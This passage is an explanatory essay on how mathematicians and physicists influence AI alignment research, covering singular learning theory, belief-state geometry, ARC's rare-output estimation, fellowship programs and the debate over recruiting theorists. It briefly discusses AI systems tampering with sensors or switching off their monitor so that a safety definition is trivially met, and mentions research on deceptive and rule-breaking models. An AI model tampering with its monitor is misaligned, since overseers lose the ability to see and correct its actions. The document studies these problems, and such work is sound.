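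For a model with one parameter, w, let K(w) be how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones. If K(w) = w², then K is below a small number ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If K(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval is ten times as long for the flatter curve.

The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the *learning coefficients* of the two solutions. Watanabe's formula for the *free energy* of a solution is approximately

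F = nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss (how badly it predicts) and λ is its learning coefficient. In Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to parameter settings, lower free energy means that a solution is more probable. If the two solutions have the same loss, then at n = 1,000 the flatter one is ahead by

0.25 × ln 1,000 ≈ 1.7.

That makes it about e^1.73 ≈ 5.6 times as probable. An exact calculation, with all values of w equally likely beforehand, gives 5.75, so the formula works well here.

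Suppose the steeper solution predicts slightly better, with a loss lower by 0.005 per example. Its advantage grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the flatter solution's advantage grows only with the logarithm of n.

| Training examples | Advantage of the flatter solution | Advantage of the more accurate solution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 5.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 50.00 |

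The accurate solution becomes more probable than the flatter one once there are more than about 280 examples. Timaeus's researchers therefore look for stages in training when a network might move from a simple solution to a more complicated one.

A mathematics graduate can check all of this in a few minutes, because it only requires solving two inequalities and comparing powers. More training helps when parameters interact. Imagine a tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, when the correct output is always zero. The loss is K = (uv)², and it is zero whenever u or v is zero, so the best settings form a cross. Within the unit square, the area where K is below ε is

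√ε × (1 + ln(1/√ε)).

The exponent is still 1/2, although there are two parameters, and the crossing point adds a logarithm. Classical statistical methods assume a single best point at the bottom of a bowl, so they fail at such crossings. Algebraic geometers handle them with resolution of singularities, a technique that changes the coordinates until the loss is a simple product of powers. Someone who already knows the technique can concentrate on learning how neural networks work.

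### Measuring a real network

Nobody can do this calculation for a network with a billion parameters, and it is difficult even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier formula that works at well-behaved points but can be far from the known value at singular ones.

Researchers estimate the coefficient instead. They start from the trained parameters, sample nearby settings at random, favoring those with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. In the one-parameter examples, the average rise is 1/(2n) for w² and 1/(4n) for w⁴. Multiplying by n gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4. In a real network, researchers must also decide how far the random settings may move and check that the trained parameters are at or near a minimum.

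They also need evidence that ordinary training, which adjusts a single set of parameters step by step, behaves like Bayesian statistics. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call this correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

The early experiments looked for stages in training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its learning coefficient throughout training. Plateaus in the estimate divided training into five stages. The model first learned which word fragments tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and then how to continue a sequence by copying what had followed the same words earlier in the text. Most stages matched a visible change like these. This was a good result for a new method, but the model was tiny and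 the researchers had to look for the changes after drawing the stage boundaries.

Wang and Murfet, who both work at Timaeus, went further in January 2026 by trying to choose which solution a network learns. They trained transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. On the excluded strings, a network that checks nesting scores close to 1, while one that counts scores close to 0.

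On the original data, the average score was 0.310, so most networks counted. Wang and Murfet measured which training examples would raise each solution's learning coefficient. A higher coefficient should make a solution less likely. They generated more examples of each kind and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. Adding strings that were nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end reduced the average score to 0.004, and all 100 networks counted. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses raised the average to 0.497.

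This is relevant to alignment because the researchers changed how the networks behaved on unfamiliar strings without ever showing them a string on which the counting and nesting rules disagree. But the team had designed the second dataset to raise the learning coefficient of counting, and instead the coefficient fell for both solutions, further for nesting. The theory correctly predicted which way the networks' behavior would shift, but not why, which would be a serious weakness if someone used the method to make a large model safer.

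The measure used to select the examples, *susceptibility*, comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetization responds to an outside field. Here it describes how the solution responds to a small change in the data. Wang and Murfet also cite a study they wrote with Andrew Gordon and others, in which half of the patterns this measure revealed in one small language model matched features that a standard interpretability method had found in a larger one. This result, though from the same group, is some evidence that the measure detects real structure.

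### An outside test at a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), UCLA computer scientists Ji, Wang and Sun compared the two approaches in a larger model, Pythia-1B, at 154 points in its training. They first switched off parts of the network to identify 26 components that help it choose the right closing bracket. They then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 components and checked whether that shape changed when a component's effect on the predictions changed.

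The median rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order. Much of this agreement came from a trend across the whole model, because comparing each component with the typical effect of all the others gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. At the end of training, the estimated learning coefficients ranked components similarly to the effects of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64. This fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, perhaps partly because the team hadn't identified the relevant components on such text.

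Ji and colleagues also found that the standard way of drawing random settings moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the computation they wanted to study. When they kept the samples close to the original weights, the loss was very nearly quadratic. For the smallest moves they tested in detail, a quadratic approximation was typically off by 0.04%.

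That is a problem for the example with w⁴, whose advantage comes entirely from how its loss differs from a quadratic. In Pythia-1B, the non-quadratic part followed a trend shared by all components and did not show which ones mattered for the task. The number of directions constrained by the data was more informative, but statisticians can estimate it from ordinary curvature. That number also had no fixed value, because it rose as the team measured more finely. Ji and colleagues tested one model and mostly one artificial task, so the non-quadratic part could still matter elsewhere.

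Singular learning theory has spread well beyond the people who brought it into alignment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes the local learning coefficient among the methods it covers. Computer scientists with no apparent connection to Timaeus are now studying where it works.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Simplex asks what a network should represent internally if it predicts well, and takes its answer from computational mechanics. To predict a process with hidden states as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each state and update those probabilities after every observation.

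For example, suppose a machine is in mode A or mode B and prints x or y at each step. It prints x 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, and after each step it switches modes with a probability of 10%. An observer who starts at 50% for A and sees an x should move to 80%. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability of A on the next step is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A second x raises this to about 0.84, while a y lowers it to about 0.43. Each history of symbols corresponds to a point between 0 and 1. With three hidden states, each history corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points form a fractal.

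In 2024 Adam Shai, Riechers and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. At each step, the network stored its working information as 64 numbers. The researchers found a linear map from these numbers to the triangle that produced the predicted fractal. In a second process, some histories lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, and the network represented these histories differently.

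Alignment researchers hope to read what a network believes about the world from its internal state. A physicist with the right background could predict the fractal before anyone trained the network, which makes this a stronger test than finding a pattern first and explaining it afterward. But the researchers built the process themselves, so they knew its hidden states. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English text, so the theory can't yet provide a similar picture for a commercial language model.

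By 2025 researchers had moved on to how transformers do these calculations. Mateusz Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied how attention, which processes many earlier symbols at once, can approximate updates that happen one step at a time in the theory. In 2026 Iliad devoted a full day to computational mechanics, during which students designed their own processes and then looked at the evidence from transformers.

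### Estimating what testing would miss

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something harmful, even if the behavior is too rare to show up in tests. Its researchers borrowed an idea from number theorists, who often treat quantities as independent until they find a reason not to. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed turning this habit into an exact method.

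Suppose a model causes harm only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the model causes harm on one input in 100 million, and a million random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding a case. If both conditions depend on the same feature of the input, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000. A good method would start with the smaller estimate and revise it when someone points out the shared feature, so its arguments, unlike proofs, can turn out to be wrong.

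Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related methods on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, and could run the model 65,536 times. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. At a rate of one in a million, running the model on random inputs would have only about a 6% chance of producing the token even once in that many runs.

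The method closest to ARC's theory fitted a probability distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolated from it. It did better than random testing but worse than importance sampling, an established method that searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output. The result showed that the problem was partly solvable but gave little reason to prefer ARC's approach.

The approach is still at an early stage. In January 2026, ARC published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had not fully explained, and offered them as test cases. A mathematician can make progress on such a network with pencil and paper, which helps explain why ARC still hires theorists with no machine learning experience. The method would have to work on networks about a billion times larger to apply to current models.

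### What fellowships offer

These four lines of research make mathematicians' and physicists' influence on alignment seem larger than it is, because people looking for that influence naturally start with the theories that only they could have brought. By one informal estimate, more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do experimental work. A fairer test would include everything newcomers can work on.

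*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 survey by Pranjal Garg, collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each entry by research theme. Garg, who had been applying for research posts in AI safety, regards each project as a bet on where the field will need people.

This method shows which research areas programs choose to support, but it records projects before the newcomers arrive. If a theoretical physicist joins an evaluations project and changes how the team works, the count stays the same. The lists can reflect the influence of earlier newcomers who have become mentors, but not what this year's fellows brought with them.

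How common a research theme appears also depends on the method of counting. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and gave some of them several labels. One project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and is labeled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so a count of labels would include it three times. Counting projects would also give equal weight to one with a single participant and one with six, so the most common theme may not be the one that trains the most people.

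In winter 2023–24, 52% of the presentations by MATS fellows featured interpretability research. If the same share of the 63 fellows worked on it, this one cohort added about 33 people to the subject, at least for a few months. That is equivalent to almost 7% of the technical researchers in the whole field, whose number MATS put at roughly 500.

Interpretability has attracted many mathematicians, but that doesn't mean they supplied its theory. Neel Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge, and mentors in the area gave mathematical skill a lot of weight when they chose fellows for summer 2026. But Chris Olah, who did more than anyone to start mechanistic interpretability, has no university degree, and much of the work needs only linear algebra and good experiments.

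### Tools, mentors and money

Murfet's and Riechers's training is the best explanation for their agendas, because each had worked on a theory for years before donors paid to try it out in alignment. Without them, someone might eventually have tried the same ideas, but probably later.

Most fellows arrive without a research agenda of their own. MATS chooses its mentors first and then selects fellows to suit them. Until summer 2026, when MATS introduced a central review, each mentor's stream handled its own applications from the first stage. Mentors still make the final rankings. Applicants with physics degrees can choose among the projects on offer but can rarely add their own.

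Arthur Conmy looks for people who already work fast because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to do research quickly, according to his entry in the MATS program, *Arthur Conmy*. A later version of the entry lists topics that interest him, including the internal workings of reasoning models and ways to bring out strange behavior in existing systems. Fellows can discuss ideas with him, but the discussion starts from his interests.

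Programs for people from other fields show some of the same pull toward existing research. PIBBSS recruits academics for their outside knowledge, yet a mentor praised one paper from its 2024 fellowship as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", judging it by the standards of existing work. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists past participants in the Cambridge fellowship. Among them, Severin Field, who has a physics degree, studied what experts think about AI safety, while Einar Urdshals, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics, worked on singular learning theory. Both trained in physics but worked on different topics, so their training can't fully explain their choice of project.

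Research topics at MATS changed when its mentors did. In summer 2024, MATS added at least four AI governance mentors to make interpretability less dominant, and its fellows worked on governance alongside interpretability, evaluations and the supervision of advanced models. This is consistent with mentors deciding the topics, but different mentors also attract different applicants, so that summer's fellows may already have wanted to work on governance.

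Funding affects who the mentors are. MATS has said that the number of fellows it can support depends on its funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. In winter 2023–24 it couldn't afford as many fellows as the mentors wanted, so its leaders divided the places among the mentors. A funder who likes a mentor's work can therefore increase the number of people trained in it without choosing the fellows.

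AI companies influence research agendas more directly. When Anthropic advertised its fellowship in 2024, its examples of earlier research included getting models to debate each other, tricking them into breaking their rules, and studying models with hidden harmful behavior. This is all experimental work on language models, which the company builds and needs to make safe. Even a strong topologist would have to learn this kind of research to take part.

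A company's research agenda can also change without its researchers earning new degrees. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks in full, and now aimed to solve practical safety problems directly and measure its progress by experiment. Several team members also teach or supervise newcomers, including Nanda, Conmy and Callum McDougall, who wrote much of ARENA's course, so the change probably also influences people who have never worked at the company.

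Some funders support theoretical work. Donors to Timaeus and Simplex let people use theoretical skills they already had, and the UK AI Security Institute's research fund was partly meant to do the same. A company with a product to protect has less reason to fund a theory that may take ten years to become useful.

The evidence therefore suggests that training mostly influences the few people who start a line of research, and that mentors and funders have more influence on what everyone else studies. MATS could test this by asking applicants what they want to study before they see the list of mentors, recording their degree subjects, and comparing both with the projects they later do. If physicists and software engineers with similar initial interests choose similar projects under the same mentors, their degrees have little effect on their choice of topic.

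### How a small group grows

A founder's training can have a lasting effect through hiring, making an organization more like its founders even if nobody intends it. Timaeus, for example, looks for theorists trained in the subjects its research uses. Their papers are easiest to read for people with the same training, and some of those readers apply for the next post.

Fellowships speed up the spread of research agendas when former fellows become mentors. By winter 2023–24, Hoogland, a former MATS fellow, and Murfet were both among the program's 23 mentors, offering places to people who wanted to work on singular learning theory. Urdshals came to his project on the theory through AI Safety Camp and ERA, and he is apparently the lead author of a 2026 study that estimated learning coefficients in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The same process occurs in mainstream interpretability.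 Conmy, also a former MATS fellow, tries to pair new fellows with others he already supervises, so that they learn from people he has recently taught.

Courses reach more people than any one mentor. Iliad gives a day each to singular learning theory, computational mechanics and agent foundations, which mathematicians and physicists brought to the field. ARENA has no week on any of them, and a mathematician who attends it will spend the month on experiments and may never hear of these theories. Two people with the same degree could therefore leave the two courses with quite different ideas of what alignment research is.

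These groups are closely connected. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who has worked with both Timaeus and Simplex, also helped organize Iliad's first conference. Organizers of another fellowship, Dovetail, put Iliad's course materials on their reading list. These ties make it easier for a mathematician to find colleagues and interesting problems. They also mean that enthusiasm for a theory among Iliad's students is weak evidence that the theory is useful, because the course selected mathematically strong people, who were likely to enjoy such a theory, and then taught it to them.

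## The dispute over whom to recruit

John Wentworth thinks alignment needs many more people like those who attend Iliad's events, especially physicists. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, he argued that most of the field works on the wrong problems, largely because of how it recruits. The post annoyed many researchers, including an organizer of the one conference it praised. Their replies contain the best arguments against his view.

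### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems on which they can make progress and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He sees them as like the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. His post links to earlier arguments for this claim rather than defending it, and tries to explain how this happened.

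His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, each with a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its cameras and other sensors would mislead people. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. Alice correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and switches to another topic. Bob gets small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

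A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and funders renew the grants of people with visible results. If funders renew 80% of those on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones each time, 40 and 10 people remain after the first renewal, and 32 and 2 after the second. By then 94% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems, although no funder set out to favor them. The same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones, as Wentworth admits, so selection by itself doesn't show that the field has gone wrong.

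Other people give up on a hard problem almost at once. A third newcomer, Carol, realizes that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its operators rely on, and wonders whether the operators could manage without trustworthy sensors. She sees no way to begin, so within seconds she returns to something easier. Later she finds a justification, such as that a simpler version of the problem is still useful.

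Wentworth says he has met people who don't turn back from the hard problems, most notably physicists, citing the attendees of Iliad's 2024 conference as an example. He blames recruiting for the shortage of such people. He says most newcomers came through university groups for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. These groups attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks don't know enough to get started on the hard problems.

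He puts the necessary level at roughly "physics postdoc" and thinks almost no other technical doctorate, including one in machine learning, gives comparable general skill. He has tried training people instead and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field so that they don't pick up its habits.

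### Why physicists

One reader doubted that the hard parts of alignment require the kind of intelligence a physics postdoc has. Wentworth replied that he had named physicists mostly because they know so much applied mathematics. He said people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and using the tools that work there. He also thinks high intelligence is necessary, but it wasn't his main reason for naming physicists.

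Paul Riechers came into alignment in this way, but nobody has counted the physicists whose tools didn't fit.

The implications of Wentworth's argument for mathematicians are less clear. One reader replied to his remark about other doctorates by asking, "Mathematics?" If applied tools matter most, a topologist may have fewer than a physicist, despite being better at proofs. Wentworth's study guide also suggests this, since it emphasizes statistical mechanics over analysis.

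He doesn't insist on the degree. He has only an undergraduate degree himself, and he told another reader that self-study could in principle supply most of the knowledge if the person stayed motivated. To practice solving new problems, he suggested choosing some from outside AI. His argument therefore counts more against short courses than against self-taught people, because a five-week bootcamp can teach a physicist to build a transformer but is too short to teach a programmer everything a physicist knows.

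### Theory can be the easy place to look

One critic argued that the joke also applies to mathematical theory, because a researcher can usually prove something about a simplified agent, whether or not it resembles any real system. The theorem looks rigorous even if the simplification has removed everything that makes the real problem hard. The critic admitted to overstating the case, but anyone who enjoys proofs does risk choosing problems because they are provable.

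The same critic suspected that physicists succeed in physics because they can use experiments to find out which of their theories are wrong. String theory lacks such experiments, and although its mathematics is beautiful, physicists still argue about whether it deserves more funding as a theory of everything. If the critic is right, physicists who move into purely theoretical alignment lose this way of catching their mistakes.

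Defenders of theory had some good answers. One defender thought that a real situation usually has only a few plausible mathematical models, so colleagues can argue productively about which one fits. Another pointed out that machine learning researchers idealize too. The standard theorem that neural networks can approximate almost any function holds only if the networks can be as large as necessary. Researchers can also test some alignment theories now, as Simplex did with its fractal. The comparison with string theory is strongest for theories about systems that nobody has built.

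Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, wrote a list of 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. A commenter who cited the list concluded that most people's view of the problem must be wrong, and that a determined physicist could therefore spend ten years on a question that doesn't matter. The commenter guessed that stubbornness had harmed the field about as much as the habit of choosing easy problems over important ones.

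About a year later, a reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can solve. The two sides disagree about whether the value of solving a hard problem makes up for the low chance of success. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100 times as much as solving an easy one, and a year's work has a 50% chance of solving the easy one. The hard problem is the better choice if a year's work has more than a 0.5% chance of solving it. Nobody can measure such a small chance in advance, so reasonable people can disagree about the same project indefinitely.

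### What experiments have achieved

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, thought Wentworth was repeating an old mistake by dismissing work that looks shallow but could turn out to be the first step toward the real solution. Many language researchers had dismissed neural networks as imitating language without understanding it, and GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics when it appeared.

Wentworth accepted part of this. He said he wasn't really criticizing interpretability, and that it might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This is a large concession, because interpretability has been one of the biggest areas of experimental work at MATS and is where the program's mentors valued mathematical skill most. A physicist who joins an interpretability team may therefore be doing work that both sides respect.

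Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize the conference Wentworth praised, considered mathematical research on alignment neglected and possibly crucial, but he called it silly to dismiss all other work outright. He thought research on debate was vitally important, and that demonstrations of dangerous behavior in AI systems probably influence policy more than long theoretical essays. He also feared that antagonizing mainstream researchers would make it harder to win support for theory.

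He quoted Adam Shai of Simplex, who argued that people who disagree with the mainstream have to show they can do better. Shai wanted them to test their ideas in a concrete experiment or model, partly to convince others and partly to check whether they were fooling themselves. This is a good argument against sending physicists into a separate community, where fewer people would ask for such a test.

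Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist behind infra-Bayesianism, saw MIRI's history as a warning. She thought MIRI had made solid contributions but had become something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research. She also attributed the lack of theorists to many people concluding that MIRI's whole approach was doomed when it more or less admitted defeat.

The best case for recruiting more theorists is about where one more researcher would add most. One reader told Gietelink Oldenziel that this is the important question, and that far more people already do experimental work. Someone who prefers the average experimental project to the average theoretical one could still accept that the next physicist should work on theory.

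### Qualities that no degree certifies

The reader who had doubted the need for physicists thought alignment required creativity, careful judgment about one's own reasoning and a willingness to stay confused for years. Einstein, for example, took about ten years to get from his first idea of relativity to the special theory. The reader advised against putting physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress.

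Another reader found this appealing but pointed out that such lists come from famous successes, so they can mislead just as career stories can.

If these qualities matter most, a program should select for them directly, but that is difficult with a short application. An applicant who has stayed confused for three years may have nothing to show for it, and reviewers can't easily tell that person from someone who is simply stuck. One commenter had worked on the hard problems for months at a time, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. Wentworth would blame the funders, while a skeptic might think the commenter should have stopped earlier.

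### Which premises can be checked

Wentworth's argument combines claims about recruiting with claims about what future AI systems will require. Only some of these claims can be tested with records that programs have or could easily collect.

| Premise | What could test it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Funders reward visible progress over work on hard problems | Grant renewals, sorted by type of project | Personal accounts |
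| Student groups supply most newcomers | Surveys of how people entered the field | Figures from MATS that suggest otherwise |
| The hard problems require a physicist's knowledge | Work on the same problem by people with different backgrounds, judged without names | A few careers |
| Short training can't supply that knowledge | Tests before a course and months afterward | Participants' ratings of their own skills |
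| The neglected problems will decide the outcome | Perhaps nothing until more powerful systems exist | Theoretical arguments |

MATS disputed the claim about student groups. Only about 20% of the fellows in its previous four or so programs were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X, and student groups came sixth. These figures are fairly strong evidence against Wentworth's picture of MATS. However, someone who applied because of a recommendation may have first heard of alignment from a student group years earlier, and fellows who are older than undergraduates may still know less than a physics postdoc.

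His evidence that physicists can make progress comes mostly from people he has met. Physicists who did not see how to approach the hard problems had little reason to attend a conference on alignment theory.

Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in 2025 that the program was getting better at finding and training researchers, mostly iterators, who run experiments quickly. The share of strong connectors, who link theory to experiments, seemed to have fallen, which he attributed to a shift from theoretical to experimental mentors. But he thought the number of strong connectors had generally risen as MATS grew.

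Kidd thinks it's good that fellows spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents. Wentworth would presumably count the same change as streetlighting, so the figures don't show which of them is right. One MATS mentor thought most of the projects at a recent presentation of fellows' work seemed shallow, and noted that fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show. For the next cohort, the mentor picked people who would be content to sit and think.

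A doctoral student in field theory wrote that they wanted to help with alignment but had no project in mind. The obvious step was to apply to MATS, but the student thought it would probably lead to work on easy problems rather than important ones. One reader warned that MATS would use up motivation the student needed for harder questions. Another saw little risk, since the student's physics wasn't helping alignment either and MATS fellows can change direction afterward. A third defended MATS but agreed that new researchers should be able to get one or two years of funding without a grant deadline every six months. The MATS Residency now gives a few people that much time.

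### When AI can prove the theorems

Wentworth wrote his post before AI systems could do much research mathematics. *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese article about Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI, reports that one of his students used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture in one night in July 2026. The conjecture, about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, had been open for 87 years. In September, AI solved another of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

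A week later, 25 Fields medalists responded with *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Years of training have traditionally taught people to form new questions and ideas as well as to find answers. If AI systems produce the answers, people may stop learning how to form those questions and ideas.

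Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, began *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) with a story that illustrates what such training can do. At about age 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and eventually found that doing this n times for nth powers always gives n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot.

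Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further than the medalists and argues that what machines now produce was always a by-product of mathematical work. If so, alignment researchers should still recruit mathematicians, but for their judgment about what to define and ask.

In alignment, a correct proof can be useless if it relies on a bad definition. Suppose a mathematician defines a safe system as one that never takes an action its monitor reports as harmful. An AI system might then prove that a certain design meets this definition. But a system that switches off its monitor also meets it, because the monitor then reports nothing. This is the tampering problem that Carol avoided, and producing proofs faster doesn't solve it.

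One reason to doubt that mathematicians have a lasting advantage here is that most of them may have had little practice at finding new questions. In a post that 量子位 quotes, Tsimerman wrote that solving problems is almost all of mathematical research. His main area revolves around one conjecture, and if somebody proved it in general, everyone in the area would have to find new questions, which he described as disorienting and exhausting. If he is typical, mathematicians mostly practice solving problems, which AI has become good at.

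The other reason is that the standard for human understanding may change. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that it has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce. Such interpretation would also be useful in alignment, where somebody should check that a theorem about safety means what its users think it means.

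### Choosing experiments

The medalists' view is an informed opinion about mathematics, but they have careers and students to protect. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides better evidence on a related skill, choosing experiments. It tested AI models and 24 human experts on open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each model or expert chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip.

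Each model's score depended on the computing time it needed to match the best expert on each of the eight tasks. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. A newcomer can therefore no longer safely specialize in running good experiments on problems that someone else has set.

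The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this trend continued, the multiplier would be 16 times as high after a year of retraining, though the uncertainty in the trend allows anything from about 5 to 130 times. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months. A physicist deciding whether to retrain should probably give more weight to the trend in quality if the work requires better answers, and to the trend in the multiplier if it mainly requires cheaper experiments.

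Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, but they did classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None had a truly new component. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive. The tasks may not have needed invention, or 40 hours may have been too short for it.

Another TasteVal result bears on Wentworth's reason for choosing physicists. The models often combined published methods, and did so more in their better runs, but even the strongest submissions didn't adapt an idea from another field in a non-obvious way. AI models have read far more applied mathematics than any physicist, so they should be good at borrowing tools if knowledge is the main requirement. Physicists may still be better at this, but the study didn't include any for comparison.

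The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Experimental physicists learn early to repeat measurements and account for the variation, so they have something to offer until the models learn to do the same.

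The models also seem to depend on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. With only four tasks this could be chance, and the experts never tried the version without a score. If the effect is real, AI will most speed up work on problems with a clear measure of progress, which would strengthen the selection Wentworth complained about. One of his readers worried in 2024 that AI research assistants would be better at mainstream safety work than at the core problems.

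### What retraining is now worth

Now that AI can produce many proofs easily, there is less value in retraining a mathematician whose main strength is solving problems that other people have stated. Retraining one who is good at stating problems may be more valuable than before, because that person can leave many proofs and much of the code to AI. Kidd and most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed think automation could help connectors in much the same way.

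Programs could test whether mathematicians and physicists are better at stating problems. They could describe a worry in ordinary language, such as that a system might tamper with its monitor, and give each applicant a day and the same AI tools to turn it into a definition. Other people would then look for an obviously unsafe system that meets the definition. Software engineers and AI models working alone should take the test too. If the models' definitions hold up as well as the mathematicians', there will be little reason to retrain mathematicians for this part of the work.
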